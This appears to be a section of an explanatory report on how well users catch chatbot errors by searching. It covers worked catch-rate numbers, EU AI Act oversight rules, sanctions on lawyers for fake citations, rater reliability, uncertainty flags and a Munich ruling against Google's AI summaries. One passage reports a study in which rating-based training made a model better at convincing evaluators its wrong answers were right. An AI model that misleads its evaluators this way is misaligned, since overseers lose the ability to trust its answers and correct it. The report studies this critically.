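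Choosing which answers to check by their importance avoids this problem because users don't have to sense the error. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39% said they double-check when a subject is important or the stakes are high. Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants trusted chatbots with everyday questions but not with important ones. Checking this way leaves more errors in trivial answers, where they do less damage. It fails when users don't realise that an answer matters, as a traveller who casually asks about visas might not.

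### How many errors get through

This example uses invented numbers to combine how often users check answers with how well their checks work. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and users believe every answer they don't check. They check 40% of right and wrong answers alike. Searching leads them to reject 60% of the wrong answers they check and 5% of the right ones.

Users then look up 40 wrong answers, catching 24 and confirming 16, and never look up the other 60. They also look up 360 right answers and reject 18 of them. Of the 358 answers that pass a check, 16, or 4.5%, are wrong, compared with 10% before checking.

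| Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors confirmed | Errors never looked up | Wrong among answers that passed a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24 | 16 | 60 | 4.5% |
| 30% | 12 | 28 | 60 | 7.6% |
| 5% | 2 | 38 | 60 | 10% |

When users catch 30% of wrong answers by searching, they confirm more than twice as many errors as they catch, but an answer that passes is still more reliable than an unchecked one. Passing a check is evidence that an answer is right whenever the check rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. In this example, users reject 5% of right answers, so the check would be useless if they also caught only 5% of wrong ones.

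The biggest group in the first row is the 60 errors that nobody looked up, which even perfect searching would not have caught. The number of errors caught is the total number of errors multiplied by the share checked and by the catch rate, so halving the share checked reduces it as much as halving the catch rate. If users checked 10% of the answers, they would catch only six of the 100 errors at a catch rate of 60%.

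A check can provide evidence and still do more harm than good, for example by leading users to reject right answers. With a catch rate of 30%, users reject 18 right answers and catch 12 errors. They catch more errors than they reject right answers only if the catch rate is above 45%. That standard may be too strict, because it treats both mistakes as equally harmful. If believing an error does five times as much harm as rejecting a right answer, a catch rate above 9% is enough. Users who reject a right answer may also keep looking and find it again.

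As chatbots improve, users reject more right answers for each error they catch. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same users would catch about five errors and reject about 20 right answers.

The calculation also assumes that users would have believed every answer without searching. Suppose instead that they would have rejected 40% of the errors on instinct, and that searching lowered this to 30% by making them less sceptical, as it did with readers in the American news experiments. Searching would then let four more errors through, even though the answers that passed were more reliable than the average answer. The improvement from 10% to 7.6% therefore doesn't by itself show that searching helped.

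Searching also makes people more confident in the errors it misses. Suppose that people act on half of the answers they haven't checked but on 90% of those that a search has confirmed. Without searching, they would have acted on 20 of the 40 errors they looked up. With a catch rate of 60%, they act on about 14. With a catch rate of 30%, they act on about 25, so searching leads to more harmful actions even though it reduces the number of errors that people believe. In this example, searching reduces harmful actions only if it catches more than about 44% of errors.

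The same confidence makes people act on 308 of the right answers instead of 180. That gain easily outweighs a few extra mistakes for restaurant tips, but it may not for drug doses.

People's confidence can rise even when most of their answers are wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources to Theta's wrong answers raised participants' confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although about two-thirds of those final answers were wrong.

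### Checking as a legal or professional duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or override a system's output and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

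Even then, Article 14 will not cover most conversations with chatbots, because asking a chatbot for a fact is not a high-risk use under the Act. It could cover an official who uses a language model to assess benefit applications. The official may well look up some of the model's statements, and the calculation above applies to those checks too.

Making overseers aware of automation bias will probably not be enough. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who knew terms such as "hallucination" were no more likely to check the chatbot's answers. An employer could test its overseers by mixing known errors into the output and counting how many errors they catch and how many correct outputs they reject.

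Lawyers already have a duty to check AI output. In Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, the American Bar Association told them to verify it to a degree that suits the tool and the task. In June 2025, the High Court in London ruled in *Ayinde v Haringey* and a case heard with it that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it in their work. In the second case, 18 of the 45 authorities that the claimant's side cited did not exist.

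Courts have also imposed larger penalties than the small fine in *Mata v. Avianca*. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California dispute, the retired judge Michael Wilner found a brief persuasive and looked up the decisions it cited, the kind of search the lawyers should have made. He found that some of the decisions did not exist. In May 2025 he ordered the two law firms behind the brief to pay about $31,000.

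Penalties give lawyers a strong reason to check more, but made-up court decisions are among the easiest errors to catch. Catching a near miss, such as a real decision that doesn't support the lawyer's point, requires reading the decision. Lawyers also have opponents and judges who check their work independently, which few chatbot users have.

AI companies pay people to rate models' answers, sometimes with the help of a search engine, and use the ratings for training. A false confirmation is more serious here because the model may learn to repeat the error. In 2024, Google DeepMind compared the verdicts of its SAFE fact-checker with those of paid raters on about 16,000 facts. The verdicts matched on 72%. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76 and the raters right in 19. If those cases were typical, the raters were wrong about at least a fifth of the facts.

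Training on ratings can also make errors harder to spot. In a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, this kind of training made a model better at convincing evaluators that its wrong answers were right, without making it better at the task. The evaluators did not search the web. But if a company trains a model on ratings from people who do, the training could favour errors that a quick search tends to confirm.

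### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In the separate method that Berger and colleagues tested, a second person settles disagreements between the first person and the AI. This method beat AI advice in all ten of their datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. In the five datasets that allowed a comparison by skill, the least accurate people gained 8 points and the most accurate gained 1.9.

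The main drawback is the labour required. The second person was needed for 22% of cases in the dataset that was easiest to agree on and 49% in the hardest.

The method also depends on people being fairly good at the task. Suppose that there are two possible answers, that the AI is right with probability q and each person with probability p, and that their errors are independent. Then

accuracy = pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q

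The three terms cover the cases in which the first person and the AI are both right, only the two people are right, and only the AI and the second person are right. If the AI is right 90% of the time, people who are right 80% of the time raise accuracy to about 93%. If the people are right only 60% of the time, accuracy falls to 79%, well below the AI's own 90%. The people have to be right at least 75% of the time for the method to match the AI.

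For 1,000 answers, two people who are each right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, would catch 64 of the 100 errors and reject 36 of the 900 right answers. Together they would have to make 1,260 judgements, compared with 400 search checks in the earlier example. Independence is also hard to achieve, because people and AI systems tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

People often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer, so many of them would fall below 75% without help. They could search the web first and look at the chatbot's answer only after reaching their own. But this loses most of the chatbot's intended time savings, so it suits a hospital or a newsroom better than someone planning a holiday.

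### Showing evidence without waiting for a search

A chatbot can also show evidence to users who would never have looked for it. When Kim and colleagues added sources to bare answers, people did not reject more right answers, but they spent about 30 seconds longer on wrong answers and 11 seconds longer on right ones. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer also fell from 65% to 47%.

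Changing the layout of the links may not help much more. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared several ways of displaying sources, and in all of them people opened the full text less than once per round of the task. Warren and colleagues' interviewees tended to prefer excerpts from the source, which take less effort to check than a link. Readers could quickly spot an invented detail by checking an excerpt. They are less likely to spot a claim that is almost correct, and an excerpt that leaves out a crucial condition could make such a claim more convincing. In Huang and Hong's small study, people who saw search results beside ChatGPT's answers accepted more of the wrong ones.

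### Checking a random sample

Random checks remove the selection problem, because a fluent error is as likely to be checked as a clumsy one. But they don't catch many errors directly. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, an organisation that checked 50 at random could expect to check five of the wrong ones and, with a catch rate of 60%, to catch three.

Search checks are mainly useful for measuring how often the chatbot is wrong, which helps the organisation decide how much other checking it needs. A sample of 50 answers gives only a rough estimate. If the true error rate is 10%, the sample could easily contain anywhere from one to nine errors (2% to 18%). With 400 answers, the range narrows to about 7% to 13%.

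Those ranges hold only if the checks are perfect. In the earlier example, users who checked 400 answers rejected 24 wrong ones and 18 right ones, an apparent error rate of 10.5%. This is close to the true rate only because the number of right answers they rejected was close to the number of wrong answers they missed. If they had caught only 30% of the wrong answers, the apparent rate would have been 7.5%. An organisation can correct for this if it knows how well its checkers perform, which again requires testing them on answers whose accuracy it already knows. None of the experiments with chatbots tested random checks, so the practical value of such checks is uncertain.

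### Flagging uncertain claims

If a chatbot can flag the claims that are more likely to be wrong, users can focus their checks on those. Suppose that it flags 200 of its 1,000 answers and that these include half of the 100 errors. Users who check every flagged answer and catch 60% of the errors among them will catch 30 errors and reject about eight right answers. The users in the first example made twice as many checks, but caught only 24 errors and rejected 18 right answers.

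The 50 unflagged errors are the danger, because users may take the lack of a warning to mean the answer is correct. A model that has copied a mistake from a website may have nothing to indicate that its answer is wrong.

Flags seem to have little influence on what people believe. In the large experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants gave answers labelled high-confidence an average of 3.77 on the five-point accuracy scale and those labelled low-confidence 3.62. Participants were not allowed to look anything up, so flags could still be useful as a prompt to search. Some of the people the researchers interviewed said they would use flags that way.

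Flags can also make people more likely to reject correct answers. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output had this effect, although it also reduced overreliance.

### Whether user checking is an adequate safeguard

Google argued in its defence before a Munich court that users could verify the sources of its AI summaries through the links and knew not to trust AI blindly (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). The summaries had falsely linked two Munich publishing companies to subscription traps and fraud. The court held Google directly liable. It described the summary as "a self-contained statement" and found that nothing in it warned readers that it might be unreliable. Google said it would appeal.

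There is a reasonable case for relying on users. They can tell more easily than the company how much an answer matters, so they can check a drug dose and ignore a mistake in film trivia. Most answers are right, and by the calculation above, even a mediocre check makes an answer more trustworthy. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which users saw hallucinations as manageable because they could check answers elsewhere. Making companies liable for every error could also lead them to withhold useful answers. Google, quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), says that "people can dig deeper and verify."

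Critics reply that people rarely check AI answers, and that checking everything would defeat the purpose of a product people use to save effort. Yazan and colleagues cite a finding that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain claims worth checking. Many users asked the chatbot because they didn't know the subject, so they are poorly placed to choose which of those claims to check.

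The Munich case adds a stronger objection, that the person who could check is not always the person who gets hurt. If 10,000 people read a summary saying that a publisher runs a scam, 40% of them check, and 60% of those who check discover the truth, 7,600 would still believe it. The publisher can't make readers check, but Google can fix the summary for all later readers with one correction.

This objection is persuasive for false statements about other people, and for any error that a company repeats to many users. Relying on users is easier to defend when an answer is unique to one conversation and only that user will bear the consequences. Even then, a company that counts on users to catch its errors should have to show that they do. It could learn a great deal without inserting deliberate errors, by finding answers in its logs that later proved wrong and counting how many users had opened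 a source, searched again or challenged the answer.
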